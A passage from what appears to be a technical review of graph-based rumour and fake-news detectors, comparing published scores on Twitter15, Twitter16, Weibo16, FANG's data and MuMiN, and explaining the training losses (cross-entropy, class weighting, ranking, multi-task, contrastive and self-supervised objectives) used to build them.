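The graph is also less connected than its size suggests. Twitter15 has 331,612 posts by 276,663 users, so at most a fifth of the users can have posted more than once. Users who appear only once don't link messages to each other, so any benefit from the graph must come from the minority of repeat users, profile numbers such as follower counts, or both.

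Yuan and colleagues also tested early detection. With only the posts from the first four hours, GLAN reached 94% on Weibo16, 88% on Twitter15 and 90% on Twitter16, close to its final scores. Later posts therefore added little on these datasets, which is encouraging for catching rumours early, although all of these messages went on to spread widely.

### Words as nodes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Early Detection of Rumors on Twitter*, added words to the graph, so its nodes are messages, words and users. Each message is linked to the words it contains and to the users who reposted or replied to it, and two words are linked if they often occur close together. Reposting and replying count as the same relation, although a reply may well dispute the message.

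The detector splits this graph into one part with messages and words and another with messages and users. Each part has its own attention network, so each message gets two vectors, one from its words and one from the users connected to it. A second attention step combines the vectors, using one weight for words and one for users. It computes each weight by averaging over all the nodes in that part, so every message gets the same two weights, whether it has 60 reposts or 2,000.

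The combined detector reached 91.1% on Twitter15 and 92.4% on Twitter16. With words alone it reached 81.3% and 81.0%, and with users alone 56.0% and 69.0%. Words are clearly more informative than users, but adding users still raises the score by about ten points.

With users alone, the F1 score on Twitter15 was 0.81 for non-rumours but between 0.43 and 0.54 for false, true and unverified rumours. Words alone scored 0.71 on non-rumours. Huang and colleagues suggest that more credible users respond to non-rumours and that such posts spread along more regular paths. On this evidence, a message's audience is much more useful for detecting whether it is a rumour than for deciding whether the rumour is true. The pattern is weaker on Twitter16, where the users-only scores for the three kinds of rumour are between 0.63 and 0.70.

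### How far apart the scores are

The 2020 network scored higher than GLAN by 0.6 points on Twitter15 and 2.2 points on Twitter16, which is a difference of about two and four test messages. Both teams set aside 10% of each dataset for tuning and divided the rest three to one between training and testing, leaving about 335 test messages for Twitter15 and 184 for Twitter16. If each detector has an accuracy near 90%, chance alone can move a score by about three points on the larger test set and four on the smaller one.

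The published tables also give different scores for the older methods. Huang and colleagues list GLAN at 89.0% on Twitter15, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported 90.5%. The gap is larger for the method that classifies sequences of users. Yuan and colleagues copied its Twitter15 score of 84.2% from earlier work, while Bian and colleagues ran their own implementation and got 47.7%. Bi-GCN's lead over this method is 41 points if the lower score is used and about four if the higher one is.

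Some scores for individual classes also appear under different classes in different papers. Yuan's and Bian's tables give the same four numbers for an old decision-tree method on Twitter15, but 0.733 is listed under "non-rumour" in one and "true rumour" in the other. Combining figures from different papers can therefore mislead readers about which class a detector handles best.

GLAN scored about two points higher than Bi-GCN on each Twitter dataset and 1.5 points lower on Weibo16. The two models used different random splits, and GLAN had user data that Bi-GCN lacked. The published scores on these three datasets therefore show no clear advantage for typed relations.

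### Articles, outlets and stances

Other typed detectors judge news articles instead of individual messages. *FANG* (Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2020) builds a graph of articles, the outlets that published them and the Twitter users who shared them. Users are linked to the accounts they follow, outlets to the outlets their homepages cite, and articles to their publishers. Each link between a user and an article records the user's stance as neutral support, negative support, denial or plain reporting. Posts that contain only the headline count as plain reporting. A language model trained on about 2,100 human-labelled pairs of texts classifies other posts as support or denial. It classified 89% of test pairs correctly, so some stance links in the graph are wrong.

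FANG computes the vectors of users and outlets with GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a limited number of neighbours for each node and combines their vectors with the node's own. For an article it also reads the users' reactions in order of time, with the stance and the delay since publication attached to each. Training minimises the sum of three losses, which are measures of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{stance}}$$

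The news loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{news}}$, is large when the predicted probability disagrees with the article's label. It is the only one of the three that needs fact-checkers' verdicts. The proximity loss compares pairs of nodes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}} = -\sum_{r}\Big(\sum_{p\in P_r}\log\sigma(z_r^{\top}z_p) + Q\sum_{n\in N_r}\log\sigma(-z_r^{\top}z_n)\Big)$$

Here $z_r$ is the vector of node $r$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. $P_r$ contains nodes that a short random walk from $r$ reaches, $N_r$ contains nodes far from $r$, and $Q$ sets the weight of the distant nodes. The loss falls when nearby nodes have similar vectors and distant nodes have different ones. Nguyen and colleagues justify this loss by the echo-chamber effect, in which friends share opinions and outlets cite others like themselves. They compute it once among users and once among outlets and articles.

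The stance loss uses the kinds of link between users and articles. Each stance $c$ has its own two matrices, $A_c$ for users and $B_c$ for articles, and the detector predicts a user's stance from the match between the two transformed vectors:

$$f(u,a,c) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\big((A_c z_u)^{\top}(B_c z_a)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{stance}} = -\sum_{u,a}\log f(u,a,c_{ua})$$

In the second formula, $c_{ua}$ is the stance that user $u$ took on article $a$, so a user who denies a story and one who supports it can have very different relations to the same article. The loss trains the vectors on every reaction, including reactions to articles that nobody has checked.

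Nguyen and colleagues tested FANG on 1,054 articles with verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact. It scored an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.706 for a GCN and 0.553 for a text-only classifier. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen article of one class above a randomly chosen article of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The GCN is also typed in a simple way, because the team ran it on a separate set of links for each relation and joined the outputs.

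Leaving out the time of each reaction lowered FANG's score to 0.718, so timing accounts for about three quarters of its lead over the GCN. Without the stance loss, FANG scored 0.741. The stance loss mattered more when labels were scarce. Removing it lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.04 when 30% or 50% of the articles were used for training.

*Joint Credibility Estimation of News, User, and Publisher* (2023) extends the R-GCN idea to estimate degrees of credibility for stories, users and publishers together. Its role-relational GCN gives each type of node its own vector space and uses relations to connect these spaces. It outperformed earlier approaches at all three tasks on the PolitiFact part of *FakeNewsNet* and on a new dataset with graded credibility. The joint design can use what is known about an outlet to judge a story that few people have shared, but this could cause errors because unreliable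 outlets sometimes publish true stories.

FANG's vectors can also help classify news outlets by reliability. After training FANG on articles, Nguyen and colleagues combined its outlet vectors with the text of the outlets' sites and articles to separate 129 highly factual outlets from 103 unreliable ones. They got an AUC of 0.80, against 0.58 for the baseline.

*Mining User-aware Multi-relations for Fake News Detection* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Us-DeFake, a detector that first appeared in 2022 and uses a graph with two layers. One layer contains articles and the posts that spread them, and the other contains users with links to the accounts they follow. Links between users and their posts connect the layers. Each layer has its own neural network, and the one for users learns by reconstructing who follows whom. The detector then adds each user's vector to the vectors of that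 user's posts. Articles have no direct links to users, so information about users reaches them only through the posts.

Su and colleagues trained and tested Us-DeFake on 395 PolitiFact articles and 4,047 GossipCop articles. With plain GCN layers, it scored 96.7% on PolitiFact and 97.4% on GossipCop, and with attention it scored 97.9% and 95.4%. GraphSAGE, run on the posts without any users, scored 91.4% and 94.1%. In the ablation, the part of Us-DeFake that handles only posts also scored above 90%. Adding users raised the scores, and adding them during training raised the scores further.

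Most of the accuracy therefore came from the untyped graph of posts. The remaining gain reflects extra data as well as extra relations, since the GraphSAGE baseline did not use the 16 million follow links in the PolitiFact graph. Each PolitiFact test part has 79 articles, so a gain of 5.3 points is about four articles. Two of the text classifiers in the comparison were weak baselines, scoring 44% and 47% on GossipCop, where always answering "real" would score 60%.

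### Typed and untyped networks on the same articles

Cui, Na and colleagues (2021) tested typed relations directly on FANG's data in *Meta-Path-based Fake News Detection Leveraging Multi-level Social Context Information*. They compared their own detector, Hetero-SCAN, with standard networks, using the same articles and features for each.

Hetero-SCAN follows paths from an article to other articles from the same publisher and to other articles that the same user shared. It gives each type of node its own matrix and learns a vector for each relation. It uses attention to weight the publisher's other articles and a recurrent network to process the user paths in chronological order. A final attention step weights the publisher and user results against each other.

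| Method | Treats types differently? | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores with a simple classifier | no graph | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| GCN | no | 0.645 | 0.633 |
| GAT (attention) | no | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| GraphSAGE | no | 0.779 | 0.773 |
| R-GCN | yes | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| HAN (attention over typed paths) | yes | 0.662 | 0.658 |
| FANG | yes | 0.676 | 0.750 |
| Hetero-SCAN | yes | 0.831 | 0.900 |

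R-GCN beat GCN by 0.12 in F1, as one would expect if relation types matter. But GraphSAGE, which ignores types, scored slightly higher than R-GCN, and the two attention networks scored nearly the same. The test set had about 158 articles, so the gap between GraphSAGE and R-GCN amounts to around two articles. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results of GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE to their ignoring types, but this explanation does not fit GraphSAGE.

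Like R-GCN and unlike GCN, GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours. An article may have dozens of users around it, so preserving the article's own text may matter more than distinguishing publishers from users. The comparison did not test this, but the results are consistent with it. GCN and GAT scored lower than a classifier that used only the text, so their aggregation evidently lost information from the text.

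Hetero-SCAN's advantage depends on reading its input in chronological order. Replacing that step with attention lowered F1 from 0.831 to 0.759 and AUC from 0.900 to 0.823, leaving its F1 level with R-GCN's and slightly below GraphSAGE's.

On HealthStory, a collection of 1,638 health news articles, Hetero-SCAN with its own classification layer did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. Its accuracy was 71.7%, while labelling every article real would give 71.9%. Cui and colleagues think the reason is that health errors are mostly unintentional and spread like ordinary news, whereas political falsehoods return in periodic spikes. Dropping the time information raised the AUC to 0.64, so a design that relies on the timing patterns of one dataset can perform worse on another.

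The text classifiers' scores in the table are another reason to doubt the gains from graphs. Nguyen and colleagues' text classifier had an AUC of 0.553 on this dataset, but Cui and colleagues' had 0.735, which reduces FANG's lead over text from 0.20 to about 0.02. The two teams used somewhat different text features and different splits, and Cui and colleagues recovered the text of about 100 articles whose links no longer worked.

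*Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) compares propagation trees and typed graphs with hypergraphs, an alternative to typed links in which a single link can join many news items. One of its propagation-tree detectors scored 80.3% with a margin of 4.35 points on one dataset and 95.6% with a margin of 0.63 on another. On the first dataset, two designs would have to differ by much more than the two or three points common in this literature to be ranked.

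### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly compare models that use a graph with models that don't. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared standard GNNs with classifiers that process each item separately, using seven datasets. The GNNs had the highest F1 on all seven and beat an ordinary neural network by about 12 to 30 points. The comparison uses the GNN configuration with the best average F1 for each dataset, which somewhat favours the GNNs, but selection effects are usually smaller than 12 points. Links improved detection on these datasets even without relation types.

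*MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) found a similar gap on German Telegram messages. A four-layer GraphSAGE network reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for a text-only model. This coefficient is the correlation between predictions and true labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

The two models appear to have been tested on different messages. Their published precision and recall imply about 3.6 misinformation messages for every factual one in the graph model's test set, and about 3.1 in the text model's. The smallest test sets that fit these figures have 59 and 74 messages, respectively. With sets that small, the graph model would have misclassified one message and the text model nine. The graph probably helped, but its advantage may well be smaller than the two coefficients suggest.

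Researchers have also applied typed networks to data without a social network. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) applies one to LIAR, a collection of 12,836 short statements in six classes of truthfulness. Every node is a statement, and different types of link record what the statements have in common, based on the speakers' profiles. The network still uses typed relations, but the graph lacks the users and reposts that distinguish rumour graphs, so the results provide little evidence about whether social relations help.

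### MuMiN, where the scores are much lower

Nielsen and McConville tested a typed network on a larger and more varied collection. They set two tasks: to decide whether a claim is misinformation, and to decide whether a tweet discusses a claim that is. Their network, HeteroGraphSAGE, applies a separate GraphSAGE layer to each kind of link and adds up the results, much as R-GCN does. For comparison they used LaBSE, a multilingual language model that sees only the text. The table gives macro-F1 for the three versions of MuMiN:

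| Task and model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, always "misinformation" | 47.56% | 48.06% | 48.13% |
| Claims, text only (LaBSE) | 62.55% | 55.85% | 57.90% |
| Claims, typed network | 57.95% | 57.70% | 59.80% |
| Tweets, always "misinformation" | 48.77% | 48.56% | 48.87% |
| Tweets, text only (LaBSE) | 54.50% | 57.45% | 52.80% |
| Tweets, typed network | 56.05% | 54.10% | 61.45% |

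The typed network won four of the six comparisons, including both on the large version, and has the best score for tweets, 61.45%. The text model has the best score for claims, 62.55%, but this comes from the small version, whose test set has about 235 claims, only about 13 of them factual. Macro-F1 gives the factual class half the weight, so a few of those 13 claims can shift the result by several points.

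Later work using MuMiN has not always kept the task the same. *A Modality-level Explainable Framework for Misinformation Checking in Social Networks* (2022) trained an attention network on the small version of the dataset, with the official split, to explain which kinds of input drive its decisions. It kept only English tweets, four types of node and six relations, so its scores would not be comparable with the 2022 baselines.

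Scores of about 60% on MuMiN and 90% on Twitter15 are hard to compare directly because the first is macro-F1 on two very uneven classes and the second is accuracy on four equal ones. Nielsen and McConville provide a fairer comparison by running the same network on the same data with two kinds of split. The official split keeps all claims on a topic together in the training, tuning or test part. They repeated the experiment with random splits, which most papers in the field use.

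On tweets, the typed network's macro-F1 fell from 74.9% under random splits to 56.1% under the official splits on the small version, from 89.5% to 54.1% on the medium version, and from 79.8% to 61.5% on the large version. The 35-point drop on the medium version occurred even though only the choice of test tweets had changed. The text model also lost about 16 points on the small and medium versions.

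For claims, the type of split made much less difference, and on the small version the typed network did worse with the random split. The split probably matters less for claims because each claim occurs only once, whereas the medium version has about two tweet threads per claim, so a random split of the tweets often puts threads on the same claim in both the training and test sets. A network that has learned the verdict on a claim from one tweet can then reuse it for another, and the links through shared users and claims make it easier to connect the two tweets.

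The detectors that reached about 90% on Twitter15 also used random splits, so their scores measure how well a detector fits one collection, not how well it would do on a story that breaks after training. Other researchers have therefore since tested Bi-GCN on later rumours.

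## What the detectors are trained to optimise

Nearly all rumour detectors minimise cross-entropy on labelled messages, and many recent ones add further terms to the loss. Training adjusts a detector's weights to lower this loss on the training messages, so the detector can learn patterns that will not hold for later rumours.

### Cross-entropy on labelled messages

Take $N$ labelled messages, with $y_i = 1$ if message $i$ is a rumour and 0 if it is not. The loss is

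$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

One of the two terms is always zero, so each message contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. If message A from the worked example (score 0.60) is a rumour and message B (score 0.45) is not, A contributes $-\log 0.60 = 0.51$ and B contributes $-\log 0.55 = 0.60$, for a mean of 0.55. A confident mistake contributes far more than a hesitant one. Before anyone had commented on A, its score was 0.12, so it would have contributed 2.12.

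With four classes, as in Twitter15, the loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the correct class. It does not depend on how the detector divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. The loss therefore penalises mistaking a false rumour for an unverified one as much as mistaking it for a non-rumour, although only the second error would hide the message from a moderator.

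Users and comments have no labels and do not appear in the formula, but they influence training because the message's score depends on them. The error signal for each message is $s_i - y_i$, which is $-0.40$ for A and $+0.45$ for B. Training passes this signal back through every weight that contributed to the score. A, the rumour, had suspicious comments, and B, the non-rumour, had suspicious users, so one training step with a step size of 0.1 raises the comment weight from 0.90 to 0.92 and lowers the user weight from 0.30 to 0.25. Swapping the two labels would move both weights in the opposite direction.

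In a detector that learns a vector for each user, such as GLAN, the loss on message labels also changes the user vectors. If a user reposted only one training message, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to make that user's vector a marker for the message's label. Such a marker is not reliable evidence about the user's next repost.

Some designers do label comments. *HAT4RD* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) copies each message's label to all its replies and adds a second cross-entropy loss over the replies, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for the thread as a whole. Its detector is a recurrent network, which reads words and posts in sequence, not a graph network. The copied labels help the lower layers to learn, but they also label a reply such as "stay safe, everyone" as a rumour whenever it appears under one.

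Cross-entropy also cannot distinguish signs of unverified information from signs of the dataset, such as the posting date in Weibo16 or the house style of a news outlet. In *True or False* (2021), the same three researchers trained classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, on five rumour datasets and tested each one on all five. The classifiers did poorly on datasets they had not seen and missed even rumours that people could reject by common sense. The researchers propose testing detectors on pairs of messages and giving credit only when the detector gets both right.

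### When rumours are rare

Half the posts in Weibo16 are rumours, but on a real platform the share is much smaller. If it were 2%, a detector that gave every message a score of 0.02 would have an average loss of 0.098, compared with 0.69 for one that gave every message 0.5. Much of the possible reduction in loss therefore comes from learning the base rate.

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each rumour by a factor $w$:

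$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,w\,y_i\log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

With 2% rumours and $w = 49$, the two classes have the same total weight, and the best constant score becomes 0.5. For a message whose true probability of being a rumour is $p$, the score that minimises this loss is $wp/(wp+1-p)$. A message with a 2% chance of being a rumour then scores 0.50, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.84. These scores no longer estimate probabilities, but they keep the same order, so class weighting would not change an ideal detector's ranking. A real detector cannot fit every example, so the weights affect which errors training reduces most. They also give an ordinary post wrongly labelled as a rumour 49 times the weight of a rumour wrongly labelled as an ordinary post.

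Other designers reduce the loss on easy examples. *Dynamic Analysis and Adaptive Discriminator for Fake News Detection* (2024) uses plain cross-entropy on two balanced Weibo datasets but changes it for GossipCop, whose training part has 2,036 fake and 7,974 real articles:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log s_i + (1-y_i)\,s_i^{\lambda}\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

The factor $s_i^{\lambda}$ applies only to real news. With $\lambda = 1$, a real article that scores 0.05 keeps 5% of its loss, while one that wrongly scores 0.60 keeps 60%, so training concentrates on real articles that look fake. A drawback is that lowering a real article's score from 0.05 to 0.01 barely reduces the loss. Focal loss similarly reduces the loss on easy examples, but for both classes. *A Social Media Misinformation Detection Model Integrating Semantic and Twitter Features* (Peng, Lin and Han) combines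 focal loss with resampling, which changes how often each class appears in training, for a 2025 competition with very uneven classes.

### Training on pairs

Moderators who work through a list from the top care about the order of the messages more than about the exact scores. A pairwise ranking loss trains for order directly. It takes a rumour $i$ and a non-rumour $j$ and compares $z_i$ and $z_j$, the detector's outputs before the final sigmoid:

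$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i - z_j)$$

The formula also works with the scores, $s_i - s_j$, but these differ by at most 1, so even a rumour scored 1 and a non-rumour scored 0 would have a loss of 0.31. In the worked example, A's output is 0.4 and B's is $-0.2$. The loss is 0.44 if A is the rumour and 1.04 if B is. Adding 5 to both outputs leaves the ranking loss unchanged, but if A is the rumour, the cross-entropy rises from 0.55 to 2.41 because B now has a score close to 1. Averaged over all pairs, the ranking loss is a smooth substitute for the AUC, the share of pairs in the right order.

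Sorting a classifier's outputs can give a different order from training a model to rank messages directly. In PHEME, rumours make up a much larger share of the Ottawa tweets than of the Charlie Hebdo tweets. A detector can therefore lower its cross-entropy by giving every Ottawa tweet a higher score, which doesn't help rank the Ottawa tweets and may mislead on the next event. A pairwise ranking loss removes this incentive if it compares only messages about the same event, because raising all Ottawa scores leaves the difference within each pair unchanged. If it also compares messages from different events, the detector can still exploit the difference in rumour rates. The loss also treats a wrongly ordered pair the same at the top and bottom of the list, though users may never read the bottom. Because it depends only on differences between scores, it cannot by itself set the score that should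 trigger a warning.

No published graph-based rumour detector appears to use this loss. The nearest example, *Multimodal Detection of Fake Social Media Use* (Agrawal, Gupta and Narayanan, 2017), does not use a graph. It deals with tweets whose images may not show what the tweet describes. Agrawal and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors of two tweets on the same topic, one real and one fake, and trained a neural network to predict from the difference which was real. To score a single new tweet, they compared it with a fixed reference point, such as the average training tweet.

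Alone, this ranker averaged 76% to 81% recall over the two classes, depending on the reference point, while an ordinary classifier averaged 80.1%. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the ranker's outputs to the classifier as extra features, recall rose to 82.6%, or to 83.5% with a reference tweet on the same topic as well. The gain is more convincing because the test topics did not appear in training. Most of the gain came from real tweets, where recall rose from 84.1% to 89.8%, while recall on fake tweets rose by about one point. All these figures measure classification, so they do not show whether a list sorted by the ranker would be better.

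In *TweetCred*, Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2014) trained a model to rank tweets by credibility as crowd workers perceived it. They labelled about 500 tweets from each of six crises in 2013 and compared four ranking methods. They chose SVM-rank, a pairwise method, because it trained in about 10 seconds, although two others ordered the top 25 tweets much better. Reversing the ranking would not give a list of rumours, because the training grades put tweets with no information below tweets that workers found definitely not credible.

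The thesis *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) covers the related task of finding sentences worth fact-checking. Researchers usually train models for this task as classifiers but evaluate them on how well they rank sentences. The thesis pairs each sentence with similar sentences that have the opposite label and adds a ranking loss over these pairs to the cross-entropy loss. This significantly improved the ranking. Rumour detection has the same mismatch between training and use, so the method seems worth trying there.

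### Learning stance and veracity together

Multi-task training adds a second task's loss to the first's, so both tasks shape the same weights. FANG does this with stances that a classifier assigned. *Modeling Conversation Structure and Temporal Dynamics for Jointly Predicting Rumor Stance* (2019) uses stances that people labelled. Its detector, Hierarchical-PSV, classifies known rumours as true, false or unverified, so its main task is verification.

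A recurrent network first turns each tweet in a conversation into a vector. A two-layer untyped GCN then runs over the reply tree and estimates whether each tweet supports, denies, queries or merely comments. A second recurrent network reads the content and estimated stance of each tweet in order of time and predicts the verdict. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{veracity}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stance}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{stance}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\log \hat p_i(c_i)$$

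Here $C$ is the set of tweets in the conversation, $c_i$ is the labelled stance of tweet $i$, and $\hat p_i(c_i)$ is the probability the network gives that stance. The veracity loss is the cross-entropy on the verdict. With $\lambda = 0$, only the verdict trains the stance layers, which is how rumour detectors usually learn from comments. With $\lambda = 1$, every reply also contributes its own error signal.

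The extra signal should help because replies change as a rumour spreads. Support dominates early on, then denials become more common under false rumours and queries under unverified ones. On SemEval-2017, a collection of 325 conversations with stance labels, training with $\lambda = 1$ raised macro-F1 from 0.540 to 0.588 and accuracy from 53.6% to 64.3%. These accuracies are consistent with a test set of 28 conversations, in which case the accuracy gain would be three conversations.

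Adding the second task slightly raised macro-F1, from 0.317 to 0.333, and accuracy, from 35.6% to 36.1%, on the 2,402 rumour threads of PHEME when each event in turn was held out for testing. Always answering "true" would be right 44% of the time, though its macro-F1 would be only about 0.21. The detector remained close to useless for judging the truth of rumours about a new event.

The stance loss is also affected by uneven classes. Of the 5,568 tweets with stance labels, 3,685 are plain comments and only 415 are denials, so a classifier that always answers "comment" is right about two-thirds of the time. Three earlier stance classifiers in the comparison never identified a denial correctly. The GCN did, with an F1 of 0.19 on denials, but its overall accuracy was 75%, against 78% to 82% for the other three. If the network misses most denials, the veracity part loses the stance that matters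 most for false rumours. Patterns that end in denial also can't be used in the first minutes, before anyone has denied the rumour.

### Objectives that need no verdicts

Fact-checkers label thousands of messages, while platforms hold billions without labels. Self-supervised training uses the unlabelled ones by making up a task whose answer is already in the data. In masked reconstruction, the network sees a thread with some posts' vectors hidden and has to restore them:

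$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{v\in M}\Big(1-\frac{x_v^{\top}\hat x_v}{\lVert x_v\rVert\,\lVert \hat x_v\rVert}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

$M$ is the set of hidden posts, $x_v$ is a post's original vector and $\hat x_v$ is its restored vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Raising the error to a power $\gamma$ above 1 reduces the weight of posts whose vectors are already restored almost correctly.

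A contrastive loss compares threads. The designer makes two altered copies of a thread, called views, for instance by deleting a few replies, and trains the network to give the two views similar vectors while keeping them apart from other threads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp(r_1^{\top}r_2/\tau)}{\exp(r_1^{\top}r_2/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(r_1^{\top}r_n/\tau)}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the vectors of the two views, each $r_n$ is the vector of another thread, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly close matches count. With $\tau = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 between the views, and similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other threads, the loss is 0.37. If the first of those threads were about the same rumour and had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.79, and training would push the two threads apart even though they should have the same label. The loss rewards any feature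 that distinguishes a thread from the others, and topic is the most obvious candidate.

Contrastive training can instead use labels to define the pairs. In *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection*, Cui and Jia (2025) use a supervised contrastive loss and treat every unlabelled post as a non-rumour, reasoning that rumours are rare. They report better results than earlier methods on balanced and imbalanced data, and with few labels. However, in the two large collections they built from Weibo and Twitter, ordinary posts were mostly about entertainment, while rumours were concentrated in news. A network could therefore satisfy much of the objective by separating news from entertainment, but it would then flag accurate news as rumour too.

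The choice of views matters too, because the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations remove. If one view lacks the only reply that debunks the claim, training with this loss makes the network treat that reply as unimportant. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (Cui and Jia, 2025) introduced RAGCL, which deletes or masks posts with probabilities that depend on their centrality (how connected they are), so that replies in deeper conversations are more likely to be kept.

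### Pre-training on 200,000 unlabelled threads

In *Graph Representation Learning with Massive Unlabeled Data for Rumor Detection*, Cui and Jia (2025) tested whether general self-supervised methods help without any design specific to rumours. They collected 209,549 threads from Weibo and 204,922 from Twitter, all from 2022 and 2023, and represented each as an untyped reply tree. They tested three methods. GraphMAE hides half the posts and learns to restore them. InfoGraph trains each post's vector to match that of its own thread and not those of other threads. JOAO is a contrastive method that learns which alterations to use, favouring combinations that are currently hard for the network.

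They combined these with labelled data in two ways. One is to train on the unlabelled threads first and then continue with cross-entropy on the labelled messages. The other is to minimise both losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

The self-supervised loss term here covers both labelled and unlabelled threads, and InfoGraph adds a term that keeps two copies of its network consistent. The table gives accuracy for joint training on Weibo16 and on DRWeibo, a new set of 6,037 labelled Weibo threads from 2012 to 2022.

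| Method and dataset | Cross-entropy only | With self-supervised loss | With unlabelled threads too |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGraph, Weibo16 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| JOAO, Weibo16 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| GraphMAE, Weibo16 | 93.1% | 93.8% | 94.8% |
| InfoGraph, DRWeibo | 86.0% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| JOAO, DRWeibo | 85.3% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| GraphMAE, DRWeibo | 85.6% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

All three methods gained two to three points, and the unlabelled threads accounted for at least half of the gain in every row. RAGCL scored higher than all of them on Weibo16, Twitter15 and Twitter16, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but 0.1 points lower than InfoGraph on DRWeibo. The benefit is clearer when labels are scarce. After pre-training, InfoGraph reached 80.8% on Weibo16 with only ten labelled messages, compared with about 50% for guessing.

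Cui and Jia collected recent threads because old datasets differ from current posts in time and topic. They averaged their scores over ten random splits of the labelled datasets, so the test messages come from the same years as the labelled training messages. The experiment shows that unlabelled data reduces overfitting, but it doesn't test how well the detector handles new rumours. Continual learning and domain adaptation address new rumours more directly.

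### Teaching a language model who replied to whom

The same unlabelled threads can also improve the text vectors a graph network takes as input. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model*, first found that general language models helped little. On Twitter15, Bi-GCN scored 84.4% with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, 83.5% with BERT and 85.0% with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They think one reason is that such models learn how sentences follow one another within a document, whereas a reply reacts to somebody else's post.

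Their remedy, post engagement prediction, asks three questions about every pair of posts in a thread: whether one is the source message, whether both are on the same branch, and whether one replies directly to the other. Suppose Eve replies to Dev's comment on Ana's bridge message, and Finn comments on the message separately. For Ana's message and Dev's comment, all three answers are yes. For the message and Eve's reply, the first two are yes. For Dev and Eve, the last two are yes, and for Dev and Finn none is. Each question has its own loss, and the total is their sum:

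$$\mathcal{L}_{q} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(H_g H_g^{\top}),\,Y_{q,g}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PEP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{root}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{parent}}$$

$G$ is the set of threads, each row of $H_g$ is the vector of one post in thread $g$, CE is cross-entropy, and $Y_{q,g}$ holds the true answers to question $q$. Each entry of $H_g H_g^{\top}$ is the match score for two posts. In this formula all three questions share one predicted probability per pair, so the best prediction is the average of the three answers: 1 for the message and Dev, 2/3 for Dev and Eve, and 0 for Dev and Finn. The loss therefore trains the model to predict graded closeness between posts. The matrix $H_g H_g^{\top}$ is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two posts replied to the other. Cui and colleagues mention an added linear layer, which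 may let the model separate the questions.

SoLM, a new model, was trained on 2.8 billion English tweets by predicting hidden words, and then on the Twitter threads with both objectives. This took eight GPUs 14 days. Further training an existing model with the reply questions took one GPU one day and gave similar gains, mostly one to three points across several detectors and five datasets. With SoLM, Bi-GCN reached 86.6% on Twitter15 and 89.2% on Twitter16, compared with 85.0% and 87.3% without the reply questions. Leaving out the direct-reply question lowered the score by about one point, and leaving out the branch question lowered it by less than half as much.

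SoLM with a simple classifier and no graph network scored 82.6% on Twitter15 and 83.9% on Twitter16, so the graph network still added four to five points. As in the graph pre-training study, the gains were largest with few labels.

None of the three questions concerns truth. A model can answer them well by matching topics, because replies tend to repeat the words of the post they answer. Cui and colleagues' corpus may also leak information about the test data. It contains source tweets from 2015 to 2022, and the detector has to judge source tweets, some of them from 2015. Although the corpus has no labels, later tweets in it may report how a story turned out. Cui and colleagues consider the overlap minor because the corpus contains no comments. They also state that a model trained on one platform does not carry over to another, and that tasks which need up-to-date information require further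 testing.

### RumorGuard: selecting the replies that matter

*RumorGuard* makes the choice of views part of what the network learns. A small network gives every post in a thread a score between 0 and 1 for how informative it is. The detector uses these scores to draw two samples of informative posts, which form the matching pair, and one sample of uninformative posts, called the complement. Two contrastive losses join the cross-entropy:

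$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{su}}$$

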